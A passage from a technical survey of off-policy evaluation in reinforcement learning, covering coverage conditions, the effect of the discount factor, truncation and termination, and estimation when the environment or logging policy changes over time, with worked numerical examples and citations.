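Jia and colleagues leave open whether trajectories are more useful in less contrived processes. They also prove an upper bound that makes aggregated concentrability the right measure when only the Q-function is realizable. A method adapted from earlier work by Xie and Jiang compares the candidate functions in pairs, merges the states that a pair does not distinguish, and estimates the Bellman errors in the merged process. The number of transitions it needs is proportional to aggregated concentrability, times H⁶ and the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by the fourth power of the permitted error. The lower bound is also proportional to aggregated concentrability but inversely proportional to the permitted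 error, so the best possible dependence on accuracy is unknown. Merging can also help, because aggregated concentrability is 1 if all states at a step have the same value, no matter how poorly the log covers them individually.

### Feature-dynamics coverage

For LSTDQ, a small change in the discount factor can separate an easy problem from a nearly impossible one, even when the log covers all states. In 2026, Amortila and colleagues derived a coverage parameter that captures this when realizability is the only assumption about the features:

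C_φ = (1−γ)² φ_0ᵀ A⁻¹ Σ (A⁻¹)ᵀ φ_0

Here φ_0 is the average feature vector at the start under the target policy, and A is the LSTDQ matrix. With probability 1−δ, and for large n, the error in J(π) is at most about a constant times

V_max/(1−γ) × √( C_φ log(1/δ) / n )

where V_max is the largest possible value. Earlier analyses used the smallest singular value of A instead. That number changes if one merely rescales the features, and it ignores where the process starts.

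Take the one-feature example of the section on fitted value functions, in which x leads to y, y repeats, and the feature is 1 in x and 2 in y. If the process starts in x, then φ_0 = 1, Σ = 2.5 and A = (5 − 6γ)/2, so

C_φ = 10 (1−γ)² / (5 − 6γ)²

This parameter is 0.625 at γ = 0.9 but about 720 at γ = 0.83, which is close to 5/6, where A is zero. The second moment of the true occupancy ratio falls only from 1.64 to 1.44. At γ = 0.83 the log still covers both states well, but the parameter that governs LSTDQ's sampling error is 500 times as large as this second moment.

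Amortila and colleagues explain the parameter through a *compressed dynamical system*. Let B be the matrix that best predicts the target policy's next features from the current ones by linear regression on the log. Starting from φ_0, apply B repeatedly, and let μ be the discounted average of the resulting vectors:

μ = (1−γ)( φ_0 + γBφ_0 + γ²B²φ_0 + … )

If this sum converges, C_φ = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ. This is the average-feature condition again, with the compressed system in place of the real process.

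In the example, B = (1×2 + 2×2)/(1² + 2²) = 1.2. The real feature goes from 1 to 2 and stays there, but in the compressed system it grows without limit: 1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on. At γ = 0.83, each discounted term is 0.996 times the one before, so μ = 0.17/0.004 = 42.5, while the true discounted average is 1.83. Dividing 42.5² by 2.5 gives the 720.

At γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 1.08, which is also the factor by which errors grow in FQE, so the sum diverges. The formula for C_φ still holds, but it no longer describes visits of any kind. LSTDQ then acts like a weighted average of the rewards, with weights of −0.5 in x and −1 in y, and the second moment of these weights is 0.625. A small C_φ therefore means that LSTDQ has a small sampling error if the Q-function is in the class, but not that the log resembles the target policy's behaviour.

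If the features are Bellman complete, B predicts the average next features exactly. The compressed system then follows the real one, and C_φ becomes the average-feature coverage of the first table. Adding a constant feature to the example makes its features Bellman complete. C_φ is then 1.64 at γ = 0.9, where the problem becomes somewhat harder, and 1.44 at γ = 0.83, where it becomes far easier.

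The parameter C_φ includes other conditions as special cases. It equals E_ν[w²] when there is one feature per state-action pair, and the second-moment version of aggregated concentrability when there is one feature per combination of action and group of merged states. Analysts can compute an empirical version from the log by replacing A and Σ with their estimates. Amortila and colleagues prove a bound for this version that holds at any sample size but is looser by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of features. Analysts cannot check in this way whether the Q-function is in the class.

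### What extra structure makes possible

The lower bounds show that no method works for every process with a realizable Q-function and a bounded occupancy ratio. They do not apply once the analyst assumes more, and Foster and colleagues' construction shows what each extra assumption rules out.

| Extra assumption | Methods with guarantees | Why the construction violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman completeness | FQE, LSTDQ | The class would need a function for every possible planted subset |
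| A small class that contains the occupancy ratio | Minimax weight and Q-function learning, FORE with weighted FQE | The ratio class would need a function for every possible planted subset |
| Every possible next state is common in the log | Pairwise comparison of candidate functions | Logged states lead to Z, which is missing as a starting state |
| Deterministic transitions | Minimising the squared Bellman error | Intermediate states lead to random next states |

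With 100 intermediate states, half of them planted, there are about 10^29 possible subsets. Error bounds usually depend on the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, and here that logarithm grows in proportion to the number of states. Assuming that a small class contains the occupancy ratio therefore rules out the hard cases by supplying most of the missing information.

The clearest progress since 2021 has nevertheless come under that assumption. Van der Laan and Kallus prove that FORE followed by weighted FQE consistently estimates both the Q-function and the ratio if the log covers the target policy's occupancy and the analyst has suitable classes for both functions. Some earlier minimax guarantees under the same assumptions concern only the value. However, the analyst cannot verify from any log that either class contains the true function.

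The third row of the table relies on a stricter condition on the data, that P(s′ | s, a) is at most a constant times the frequency of s′ in the log. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) describes this as even stronger than covering every candidate policy. The condition can fail in ordinary processes. For example, if each state has its own single successor and the log contains a million equally common states, the constant must be at least a million.

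### Weak overlap

When the number of states is infinite, the occupancy ratio often has no upper bound, even for similar policies. Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, give the example of a queue in which the target policy attracts more arrivals than the behaviour policy. In the simplest such queue, the long-run probability of k customers is (1−ℓ)ℓ^k, where ℓ is the arrival rate divided by the service rate. If ℓ is 0.5 under the behaviour policy and 0.6 under the target policy, the state ratio is 0.8 × 1.2^k. This ratio grows without limit as the queue lengthens, but long queues are so rare under the behaviour policy that its second moment is only 1.14. If the target policy raises ℓ to 0.75, the second moment is infinite.

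Mehrabi and Wager replace the bound on the state ratio with a bound on its tail. Under *weak overlap*, the share of logged states whose ratio exceeds y shrinks at least as fast as y^−(1+δ) for some positive δ. The ratio's second moment is finite whenever δ exceeds 1. In the queue, δ is about 2.8 for the first target policy and 0.7 for the second.

Mehrabi and Wager's estimator is double reinforcement learning, except that it lowers any estimated state ratio above a threshold to that threshold. This limits the influence of a few extreme states. It adds little bias if the fitted Q-function is accurate, because the ratios only multiply the Q-function's temporal-difference errors. For δ above 1, the error shrinks as fast as under full overlap, in proportion to 1/√T for a trajectory of T steps, and the usual confidence intervals remain valid. For δ below 1, the estimator converges more slowly.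 They prove that no method can converge faster across a broad class of processes in which the influence of the past fades fast enough.

In their simulations, truncation was crucial when some ratios were large. The theory still assumes that the behaviour policy is known and that action ratios are bounded, so it covers rare states but not rare actions.

### Stopping at the edge of the data

If the log lacks some of the state-action pairs that the target policy would visit, truncation cannot supply the missing rewards. van der Laan and Kallus adapt FORE to estimate only the discounted occupancy that the target policy accumulates before it first reaches an uncovered pair. Multiplying the resulting ratio by the rewards and averaging over the log gives the normalised value earned up to that point. If rewards are never negative, this is a lower bound on the target policy's normalised value. The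 total stopped occupancy is at most 1 and measures how much of the target policy's discounted time the log can account for.

Suppose the log of the two-state example lacks the pair (H, 1). The target policy starts in L, usually moves to H at once, and then takes the uncovered action 90% of the time. The stopped occupancy adds up to only 0.13, and the lower bound on J(π) is 0.10, far below the true 8.1. If rewards are known to lie between 0 and 1, assigning a reward of 1 to all the remaining occupancy gives an upper bound of 8.8. Three-feature LSTDQ recovered the exact value because it made an assumption about the missing pair, and without that assumption J(π) can only be placed between 0.10 and 8.8.

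In practice, the analyst does not know exactly which pairs are covered. At each iteration, the method trains a classifier to distinguish logged pairs from those the target policy would reach next, given the current weights. It discards weight on pairs missing from the log and caps the ratio where logged pairs are too sparse. The guarantee requires a class of classifiers that can represent this decision at every iteration. Van der Laan and Kallus compare this requirement to a completeness condition, but for a yes-or-no rule instead of a value function.

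They tested the method on simulated problems in which the log covered between none and all of the situations the target policy could face. With 10,000 transitions and incomplete coverage, its median error in the stopped ratio was 0.032. Standard FORE had an error of 1.154, which fell to 0.626 when its ratio was capped at 20 afterwards. The comparison is unfair to standard FORE, which forces its weights to average 1 and so is not designed to estimate the stopped ratio. But it does show that capping large weights after the fit is a poor substitute for removing occupancy that the data do not support.

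## What the discount factor does

The discount factor γ appears in the definition of the value, in the algorithms and in the error bounds. Changing γ in the definition changes the quantity being estimated. In the two-state example, the value of the target policy is 0.9γ/(1−γ), which is 3.6 at γ = 0.8, 8.1 at γ = 0.9 and 89.1 at γ = 0.99. In the algorithms, a Bellman update multiplies the largest difference between two functions by at most γ, so exact updates converge faster when γ is small.

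The error bounds depend on γ through powers of 1/(1−γ). A single power only reflects the scale of J(π). If an estimate of the average reward per step is off by 0.01, J(π) is off by 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and by 1 at γ = 0.99, but the relative error is the same. Higher powers come from worst-case arguments and can overstate the error. Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, examine bounds for methods that search for a good policy, some of which grow as 1/(1−γ)³. Values and the differences between them never grow faster than 1/(1−γ), so in any given process these cubic bounds must overstate the error once γ is close enough to 1. In one of their examples, a standard bound is 1,000 times the true error at γ = 0.999.

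### A chance of stopping or restarting

Suppose the process stops with probability 1−γ after each step, and every reward before then counts in full. The process is still running at step t with probability γ^t, so the expected total reward is J(π). The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the expected number of steps. Li, Li and Wu (2023), in *Minimax Weight Learning for Absorbing MDPs*, construct this process by multiplying every transition probability by γ and sending the remaining probability to a final state. They point out that a process with a final state can't always be converted back to a discounted one. No single discount factor can represent a chance of ending that depends on the state, as a patient's risk of death does.

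Liu and colleagues note that if the process restarts from d_0 instead of stopping, its long-run state frequencies are the discounted occupancies. Zhang and colleagues compare this with PageRank, which ranks web pages by how often they are visited by a random surfer who usually follows a link but sometimes jumps to a random page. Restarts limit the influence of the distant past. At γ = 0.9, the process goes 50 steps without a restart only 0.5% of the time. *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same interpretation to explain that discounting reduces the variance of simulated value estimates by shortening the cycles between returns to a fixed state.

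Whether a given γ means a long horizon depends on how fast the process moves. In a proof in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) slow a process down by making it stay in its current state some of the time, then raise γ to compensate. If the two-state process stayed put with probability 10/11 at each step, its normalised value at γ = 0.99 would be 0.81, the same as the original process has at γ = 0.9.

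### Cutting trajectories short

Importance sampling on trajectories needs a finite number of steps T. Dropping all later rewards leaves out

γ^T E_π[ V(s_T) ]

which is the discounted value of the state that the target policy has reached by then. This *truncation bias* is at most γ^T R_max/(1−γ) if rewards lie between 0 and R_max. Reducing it to 1% of the largest possible value takes 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and about ten times as many at γ = 0.99.

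In the two-state example, the first 10 rewards are worth 4.96 and the first 50 are worth 8.05, compared with 8.1 for the whole sequence. Truncating later therefore reduces the bias, but it makes the trajectory weights exponentially more variable. The table shows both effects for per-decision importance sampling with 1,000 trajectories.

| Rewards kept | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
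|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.14 | 0.55 | 3.2 |
| 16 | −1.67 | 1.46 | 2.2 |
| 50 | −0.05 | 187 | 187 |

Cutting after 16 rewards is best here, but the error is still more than a quarter of the true value. With a thousand times as much data, a million trajectories, the best cut comes after 30 rewards and the error falls only by a factor of about four, to about 0.5. An analyst also can't find the best cut without knowing the bias, which Liu and colleagues call hard to control.

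Liu and colleagues divide the truncated sum by the total weight of the steps kept, 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1). With 10 steps, this gives a normalised value of 4.96/6.51 = 0.76, or 7.6 on the scale of J(π). Dividing this way amounts to assuming that later rewards resemble the early ones. It works well in this example because the process settles after one step, but it would fail if the rewards came only at the end of a long sequence.

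Methods based on single transitions do not need to truncate the infinite sum of rewards. The Bellman equation expresses that sum in terms of one reward and the value of the next state, and the flow equation does the same for occupancies. Fitted Q-evaluation leaves out later rewards if it stops after k updates, but further updates require only more computation. The log must still contain the states that the target policy reaches later, and these may be missing if every trajectory is short and starts in the same place.

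### Termination and recordings that stop

The last transition of a trajectory needs different treatment depending on why the trajectory ends. If the process itself has ended, it has entered the zero-reward final state, known as an *absorbing state*, whose value is zero. The temporal-difference error is then

r − Q(s, a)

If only the recording has stopped, the process would have gone on earning rewards from s′. The error then includes γQ(s′, π) as usual.

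Statisticians call an observation *censored* when it stops before the outcome is complete. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes the common mistake of treating time limits as real terminations. Gymnasium, a software library of test environments, issues separate signals for time limits and real terminations (*Gymnasium*, 2024). *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls making this distinction standard practice in off-policy learning.

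Treating a cut in the log as a termination has the same effect as using a smaller discount factor. If a long log of the two-state process is stored in pieces of 50 steps and the end of each piece is marked as a termination, each state-action pair appears to end the process 2% of the time. LSTDQ then behaves as if the discount factor were 0.98γ. With unlimited data, its estimate is 6.7 instead of 8.1 at γ = 0.9, and 29 instead of 89 at γ = 0.99.

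Using the value of the last recorded state avoids this error. In one experiment, Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot this way on episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. The experiment tested policy learning rather than evaluation, but it shows that short recordings can carry information about a much longer horizon.

A time limit can also be part of the task. Pardo and colleagues give an example in which a jump gives a reward of 1 but leads into a trap where the reward is −1 at every later step. Without discounting, the jump is worth 1 with one step left and −8 with ten steps left. The state must then include the remaining time, because otherwise the same state and action would have several values.

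If the recording stops before s′ is observed, the analyst has to drop the last transition. This causes no bias when the chance of stopping depends only on s and a. But if a hospital transfers patients as soon as they improve, and its records omit the improved state, the remaining transitions make recovery look rarer than it is.

### When a longer horizon does no harm

For methods that use occupancy ratios, a longer effective horizon need not increase the relative error. Consider the two-state example with reward noise of variance 1 and 10,000 independent transitions. The efficiency bound for double reinforcement learning gives these standard errors:

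| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 8.1 | 89.1 |
| Second moment of w | 2.27 | 2.64 |
| Standard error | 0.15 | 1.63 |
| Relative standard error | 1.9% | 1.8% |

The standard error grows by a factor of 11, but so does the value. This is possible in this example because the log covers all four state-action pairs well and the process *mixes* fast, meaning that its state distribution soon depends little on where it started. The target policy's occupancies therefore hardly change as γ increases.

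Slow mixing can make the error grow with γ even when coverage is perfect. Consider a process with one action and two equally common states, one of which earns 1 per step and the other 0. The process is equally likely to start in either state and stays in its current state with probability 0.99 at each step. The occupancy ratio is 1 at every γ, so coverage is perfect. But switches are rare, so each one changes the reward for a long time, and the difference between the two states' values rises from 8.5 at γ = 0.9 to 34 at γ = 0.99. With 10,000 independent transitions and no reward noise, the relative standard error rises from 1.5% to 6.6%. It levels off near 10% as γ approaches 1, because the current state has little effect on rewards after a few hundred steps and a longer horizon adds little more uncertainty.

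Coverage can also get worse as γ increases. In the 31-state combination lock, the target policy reaches the last state after 30 steps. The steps from then on carry γ^30 of the total discounted weight, which is 4% at γ = 0.9 and 74% at γ = 0.99. The random behaviour policy almost never gets that far, so a larger γ makes the target policy's value depend more on states missing from the log.

### Evaluating with a smaller discount

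Because a long horizon can increase the variance, an analyst might evaluate the policy with a smaller discount factor γ′ than the intended γ. Let Q′ and V′ be the target policy's Q-function and state value at γ′. The temporal-difference error of Q′ averages to zero when computed with γ′, so when computed with γ it averages to (γ−γ′) times the expected V′(s′). As shown for combined estimators, averaging these errors over the target policy's occupancy and dividing by 1−γ gives the error of the start value:

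J_γ(π) − J_γ′(π) = (γ−γ′)/(1−γ) × E[ V′(s′) ], with (s, a) drawn from d_π at discount γ

For γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.8 in the two-state example, V′ is 3.6 in L and 4.6 in H. The next state is H with probability 0.9, so the average is 4.5 and the fraction in front is 1. The estimate is therefore 3.6 instead of 8.1. Since V′ cannot exceed R_max/(1−γ′), the difference is at most

(γ−γ′) R_max / ((1−γ)(1−γ′))

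which is 5 here. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe this bound as usually very loose in practice. It is close in this example because the target policy earns almost the maximum reward.

Much of the bias comes from the change in scale. Multiplying the estimate by (1−γ′)/(1−γ) = 2 raises it from 3.6 to 7.2 and leaves a bias of −0.9. With noisy rewards and n transitions, the variance is 227/n at γ = 0.9, 49/n at γ′ = 0.8, and 196/n at γ′ after rescaling. By these large-sample formulas, the smaller discount factor gives a lower mean squared error only with fewer than 9 transitions, or fewer than 39 if the estimate is rescaled.

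The gain can be larger in harder problems. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why. Multiply the temporal-difference error at γ′ by γ/γ′:

(γ/γ′) r + γ V(s′) − V(s) − (γ/γ′ − 1) V(s)

Apart from the last term, this is the error at γ with slightly larger rewards. The last term pulls V(s) towards zero, as a penalty on V(s)² would. Lowering the discount therefore works as *regularisation*, which adds some bias but keeps estimates from fitting the noise in a small sample.

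Amit and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random processes with 16 states each, at an intended γ of 0.99. A smaller discount factor significantly reduced the error of ordinary temporal-difference learning when there were few trajectories. It helped more when the process mixed slowly and when the data were spread evenly over the states. A penalty on the squared coefficients did about as well without changing γ. They used data from the target policy and measured the error over all states' values, so the tests do not show how much a smaller discount factor would help in off-policy evaluation of J(π).

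A smaller discount factor is easier to justify when the aim is to find a good policy than when it is to evaluate one. In Petrik and Scherrer's experiments with the game Tetris, one learning method removed about 4,000 lines per game at γ = 1 and more than 20,000 at γ between 0.84 and 0.88. Jiang and colleagues found that the best γ for planning rises with the amount of data. A policy can be good even if the values used to find it are far too low, as long as they rank the actions correctly. In evaluation, the value estimate is itself the result, so its bias is an error in the result. A smaller discount factor can also stop fitted Q-evaluation from diverging, as it does when γ is below 5/6 in the one-feature example, but the method then converges to the value at that smaller factor.

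### As γ approaches 1

As γ approaches 1, J(π) usually grows without limit, but the normalised value approaches the *average reward* per step. In the two-state example, the normalised value is 0.9γ, so the average reward is 0.9. If the target policy can reach every state from every other, this average does not depend on the starting state. It suits a queue or a traffic-light controller that runs indefinitely. It is useless for hospital stays, because every stay ends and the average over infinite time is zero. Li, Li and Wu instead estimate the undiscounted total reward until the episode ends. Without discounting, no factor γ^T limits the bias from truncating episodes at step T, so the bias depends on how often episodes last longer than that.

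The Q-function also needs a new definition, because the undiscounted sum of rewards is infinite. As Mehrabi and Wager define it, the *differential* Q-function adds up the differences between each reward and the average reward R̄. Its Bellman equation is

Q(s, a) + R̄ = r(s, a) + E[ Q(s′, π) | s, a ]

Adding a constant to Q leaves the average-reward Bellman equation unchanged, so only differences between values matter. In the two-state example, V(H) − V(L) = 1 and R̄ = 0.9 satisfy the equation. Without discounting, the Bellman update is not a contraction in general, and Lazić, Yin and colleagues (2020) knew of no convergence guarantee for fitted Q-iteration in this setting. Their paper, *A maximum-entropy approach to off-policy evaluation in average-reward MDPs*, bounds the error of a different method, which estimates how the features change from one step to the next. The bound depends on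 the mixing time of the behaviour policy instead of the effective horizon. It assumes that rewards and feature dynamics are linear and that the logged data cover all feature directions.

When γ = 1, the starting term (1−γ)d_0 drops out of the flow equation for ratios, so the equation determines w only up to scale. In the two-state example, doubling the correct weights would still satisfy the equation but give an average reward of 1.8. The analyst must also require the weights to average 1, which Liu and colleagues found helpful even for γ below 1.

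This requirement cannot fix DualDICE, which writes w(s, a) as v(s, a) − γE[v(s′, π) | s, a]. At γ = 1, that difference averages to zero over the target policy's long-run distribution for any bounded v, because s and s′ have the same distribution. But the average of w over that distribution equals its second moment under the data distribution, which is at least 1, so no bounded v satisfies the equation. Estimation becomes harder even before γ reaches 1. In the two-state example, v is between 262 and 267 at γ = 0.99, more than ten times as large as at γ = 0.9, so an error of 1% in v is almost as large as the largest ratio, 3.2.

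GenDICE avoids v and penalises weights that do not average 1. The size of the penalty does not matter in theory, because the true ratio makes both the penalty and the violation of the flow equation zero. Zhang and colleagues prove the same for GradientDICE at γ = 1. If every state can be reached from every other, all solutions of the flow equation are multiples of one another, and the penalty selects the true ratio.

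Fitting values may be easier than fitting ratios. In the experiments of *Average-Reward Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Function Approximation* (2021), two value-based methods consistently estimated the average reward more accurately than a competitive ratio method. The paper suggests that this is because adding any constant to a correct value function gives another correct one, whereas only one ratio is correct.

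## When the environment or the logging policy changes over time

Researchers use the word "stationary" for four different properties, and most estimators need only some of them. The transition and reward laws can be constant over time, which is the time-homogeneity condition of the first section. The target policy can be constant, meaning that its action probabilities depend on the state but not on the time, and so can the behaviour policy. The logged process can also have settled, meaning that its state frequencies no longer change from one step to the next. As Uehara and colleagues point out, a constant behaviour policy does not guarantee a settled log, because short trajectories may end long before their starting states stop affecting the state frequencies.

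| Method | Constant laws | Constant target policy | Constant behaviour policy | Settled log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory importance sampling | Across trajectories, but not within them | No | No, if the log records each action's probability | No |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Yes | No | No | No |
| LSTDQ, minimax weight learning, double reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Undiscounted state-ratio method | Yes | Yes | No, if the analyst estimates the pooled policy | Yes |

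Most methods still work when the behaviour policy changes, because the Bellman and flow equations hold for any data distribution ν as long as the reward and next-state distributions for each state-action pair stay the same. Suppose the behaviour policy in the two-state example chooses action 1 half the time in the first half of a long log and 20% of the time in the second half. The pair (H, 1) then makes up 14.5% of the log instead of 25%, and its occupancy ratio rises from 2.9 to 5.0. The product of the two stays the same, so the estimate still converges to 8.1. However, the estimate is less precise because the second moment of w rises from 2.27 to 3.84.

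When the environment itself changes, methods that pool all transitions can give an estimate that is wrong both before and after the change. For example, if the reward in H falls from 1 to 0.5 halfway through the log, the target policy's value falls from 8.1 to 4.05, but these methods converge to about 6.1.

In a mixed log, the pooled policy that Chen and colleagues use can depend on the state even if the original policies do not, because those policies can visit the states with different frequencies. In the mixed log above, it chooses action 1 in 41% of visits to H but only 32% of visits to L. Using the overall frequency of 35% in both states would give incorrect action ratios. Chen and colleagues also show that pooling gives the same estimate as separate ratios for each policy's data, combined with the weights that minimise the variance.

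A target policy that changes over time has a different Q-function at each step. Fitted Q-evaluation can handle this by working backwards, using the policy for the appropriate step at each iteration while still fitting to all the transitions. LSTDQ cannot handle it because it solves for a single Q-function.

The undiscounted state-ratio method needs a log whose state distribution has settled, because its loss evaluates the ratio at next states and treats them as having the same distribution as current states. A discounted version of this loss has the same weakness. If every trajectory in the two-state log starts in L and lasts two steps, 25% of the current states are H, but 50% of the next states are. The loss then gives a value of 1.3 instead of the correct 8.1. Minimax weight learning gives the correct value because it evaluates the ratio at current states.

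### What each assumption is worth

Uehara and colleagues organise the theory around three nested classes of process with increasingly strong assumptions: history-dependent, time-varying Markov and time-homogeneous Markov. In each class, the efficiency bound consists of the variance of r + γV(s′) times a squared weight. Stronger assumptions allow a less variable weight, and the time-homogeneous class also allows averaging over time. The table converts the earlier bounds for the noisy two-state example into standard errors and adds the case of a single trajectory.

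| Process | Weight | Variance shrinks as | 100 trajectories of 1,000 steps | One trajectory of 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-dependent | Product of all action ratios so far | 1/N at best | No finite bound | No consistent estimate |
| Time-varying Markov | Ratio of the policies' state-action frequencies at that step | 1/N | 0.36 | No consistent estimate |
| Time-homogeneous Markov | Occupancy ratio | 1/(NT) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

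N is the number of trajectories and T is their length. A single trajectory is enough only in the last row, where each transition is another draw from the same laws. In a time-varying process, the transition at step 50 carries no information about the laws at step 51, so the analyst needs many trajectories that pass through each step.

Redefining the state can make any of these processes time-homogeneous. Including the history in the state makes the process Markov, and including the time as well makes its laws constant. But this does not make evaluation easier, because a state that includes the time can occur only once per trajectory.

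The estimator must also use the fact that the laws are constant over time. Many analysts fit one Q-function to all NT transitions and then use it in the step-wise doubly robust estimator. Kallus and Uehara prove that this estimator's variance shrinks only as 1/N, even with the true Q-function and ratios.

### Separate ratios for each step

Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, designed an estimator for time-varying processes with a finite number of states and a horizon of H steps. It estimates the target policy's state frequencies one step at a time:

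d̂_t(s′) = Σ_s d̂_{t−1}(s) P̂_t(s′ | s)

Here P̂_t(s′ | s) is the fraction of trajectories in s at step t−1 that move to s′, with each trajectory weighted by the ratio for its latest action only. The analyst estimates the mean reward in each state in the same way, multiplies it by d̂_t, and sums the products over states and steps. The method pools trajectories that reach the same state at the same step, so the action ratios do not multiply across steps.

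With enough trajectories, the mean squared error is at most

4 τ_a τ_s (Hσ² + H³R_max²) / n

where τ_a and τ_s are the largest action and state ratios and σ² bounds the reward variance. This is within a factor of H of a known lower bound. Xie and colleagues conjecture that the extra factor is unavoidable when there are very many actions.

In the original two-state example without reward noise, their formula gives a variance of about 430/n if the rewards include the discounting. With 1,000 trajectories, the standard error is 0.66, compared with 187 for per-decision importance sampling over 50 steps. All the remaining variance comes from weighting the logged actions. With only two actions, averaging the outcomes of each action separately would remove this variance.

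One of their experiments had two states, actions between 0 and 1, and transition laws that changed at random from step to step. The process could not leave the second state, which gave rewards only in the latter half of the task. With 64 steps, the behaviour policy had a 1/64 chance of reaching that state at each step, and the target policy had almost twice that chance. The new estimator's error fell in proportion to 1/√n for n up to 4,096 trajectories. The state-ratio method stopped improving as data were added because it used the long-run distribution, in which the process is always in the second state. This test violated that method's assumptions, so it shows how much they matter rather than which method is better in general.

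### Dependent and adaptively collected data

Successive transitions in a trajectory are not independent, but theorems can often assume *mixing* instead of independence. A mixing coefficient measures how much events up to a given step can affect events at least k steps later. For double reinforcement learning with several trajectories, Kallus and Uehara require the sum of these coefficients over k to be finite. For a single trajectory split into blocks of time, they use a stricter type of coefficient, which must shrink faster than 1/k². They also assume a settled log, but describe this as a technical assumption.

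Under these conditions, dependence in the data does not increase the estimator's large-sample variance, because the temporal-difference errors of the true Q-function are uncorrelated even if successive states are strongly correlated. Each error has mean zero given the past, so the errors form a *martingale difference sequence*.

Weighted rewards lack this property. The slow process from the previous section stays in its current state with probability 0.99 and has an occupancy ratio of 1. At γ = 0.9, its value is 5, and estimating that value from the average reward over one trajectory of 10,000 steps gives a standard error of 0.50, ten times as large as with independent steps. Double reinforcement learning with exact functions has a standard error of 0.08 whether the steps come from one trajectory or are independent.

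The martingale property also holds when the behaviour policy learns from earlier data, as a recommendation system's policy often does. Past rewards may affect which action is chosen, but they don't change the distributions of the reward and next state given the current state and action. However, ordinary averages can become biased, because the number of trials they divide by may depend on the rewards. Suppose an action earns +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the system tries it a second time only if the first reward was +1. The average observed reward is then −1 with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 1/4 and +1 with probability 1/4. Its expected value is −0.25, although the true mean reward and the expected sum of the rewards are both 0.

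With adaptive data, the analyst should fit the Q-function and ratio only to earlier data, as Shi and colleagues did for learned policies by using ordered blocks. The usual confidence interval also requires the variance of the weighted errors to stabilize, which may not happen if the system stops trying some actions that the target policy takes.

### Detecting a change in the laws

In *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) developed a test for changes in the *optimal* Q-function, the Q-function of the best possible policy. They represent this function as a weighted sum of basis functions and compare estimates from before and after each candidate time. To estimate how large a difference could arise by chance, they use a bootstrap that perturbs the data with random multipliers. The test can detect both abrupt and gradual changes.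 The analyst applies it to a series of candidate times to identify the most recent change, then keeps only the data after that change.

Li and colleagues applied the method to the 2018 Intern Health Study, in which an app sent medical interns messages encouraging them to be more active. Interns may respond less as they get used to such messages. In some medical specialties, accounting for changes over time led to policies that gained about 100 steps a day per person on average. This is evidence that the method helps in learning policies, but Li and colleagues did not design it to evaluate a given policy. A change can affect the target policy's value but leave the optimal Q-function the same, for example if an action starts leading to a state where the best policy does equally well but the target policy does worse. For evaluation, the analyst would need to test the target policy's own Q-function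 for changes.

Discarding old data reduces bias but increases variance. If the reward in H falls from 1 to 0.5 halfway through the noisy two-state log, keeping only the second half removes a bias of 2.0 but doubles the variance, from 227/n to 454/n. The mean squared error is lower once the log has 56 transitions. If the reward falls only to 0.98, discarding the first half reduces the error only above about 35,000 transitions. A statistically significant change is not always large enough to justify discarding data.

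### Differences between people and periods

Laws can differ between people as well as over time. Bian, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Off-policy Evaluation in Doubly Inhomogeneous Environments*, model the reward of person i at time t as

R_it = θ_i + λ_t + r_1(s, a) + noise

where θ_i is a fixed effect of the person, λ_t is an effect of the time shared by everyone, and r_1 is common to all people and times. The next state comes from a mixture of three distributions, which depend on the person, the time, or the current state and action. The analyst estimates the reward effects by least squares, then works backwards through time to obtain a Q-function for each person and time.

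With N people observed at T times, the error depends on which value the analyst wants:

| Value to estimate | Error shrinks as (ignoring logarithms) |
|---|---|
| Average over people and times | 1/√(NT) |
| Average over time for one person | 1/√T |
| Average over people at one time | 1/√N |
| One person at one time | 1/√min(N, T) |

Adding more patients therefore does not make up for a short record when the question is about one patient. Bian and colleagues report lower errors than existing methods in simulations, and illustrate their approach on more than ten years of intensive-care records from patients with sepsis.

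The additive model allows average rewards to differ across people and periods, but assumes that the immediate effect of choosing one action over another is the same for all of them. This assumption would fail if interns gradually stopped responding to messages. Bian and colleagues describe a way to relax it. The model estimates λ_t only for times in the log, so it cannot predict the value of a policy that starts later.

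### Forecasting future performance

*Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* (2017), by Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues, treats evaluation in a changing environment as a forecasting problem. It estimates the target policy's value from each successive part of the log and extrapolates the resulting time series. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2022), by Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, extends the idea to changes that the decisions cause, such as customers losing interest after too many offers. It assumes that the rule governing how the process changes stays fixed.

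Extrapolation increases the variance. If a straight line fits the trend and the separate estimates are equally precise, the line's value at the end of the log has four times the variance of the overall average. Half a log's length past the end, it has 13 times that variance. Forecasting is therefore worthwhile only if the trend is large compared with the noise, and it cannot predict an abrupt change unlike any in the log.

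### Hidden causes of actions and outcomes

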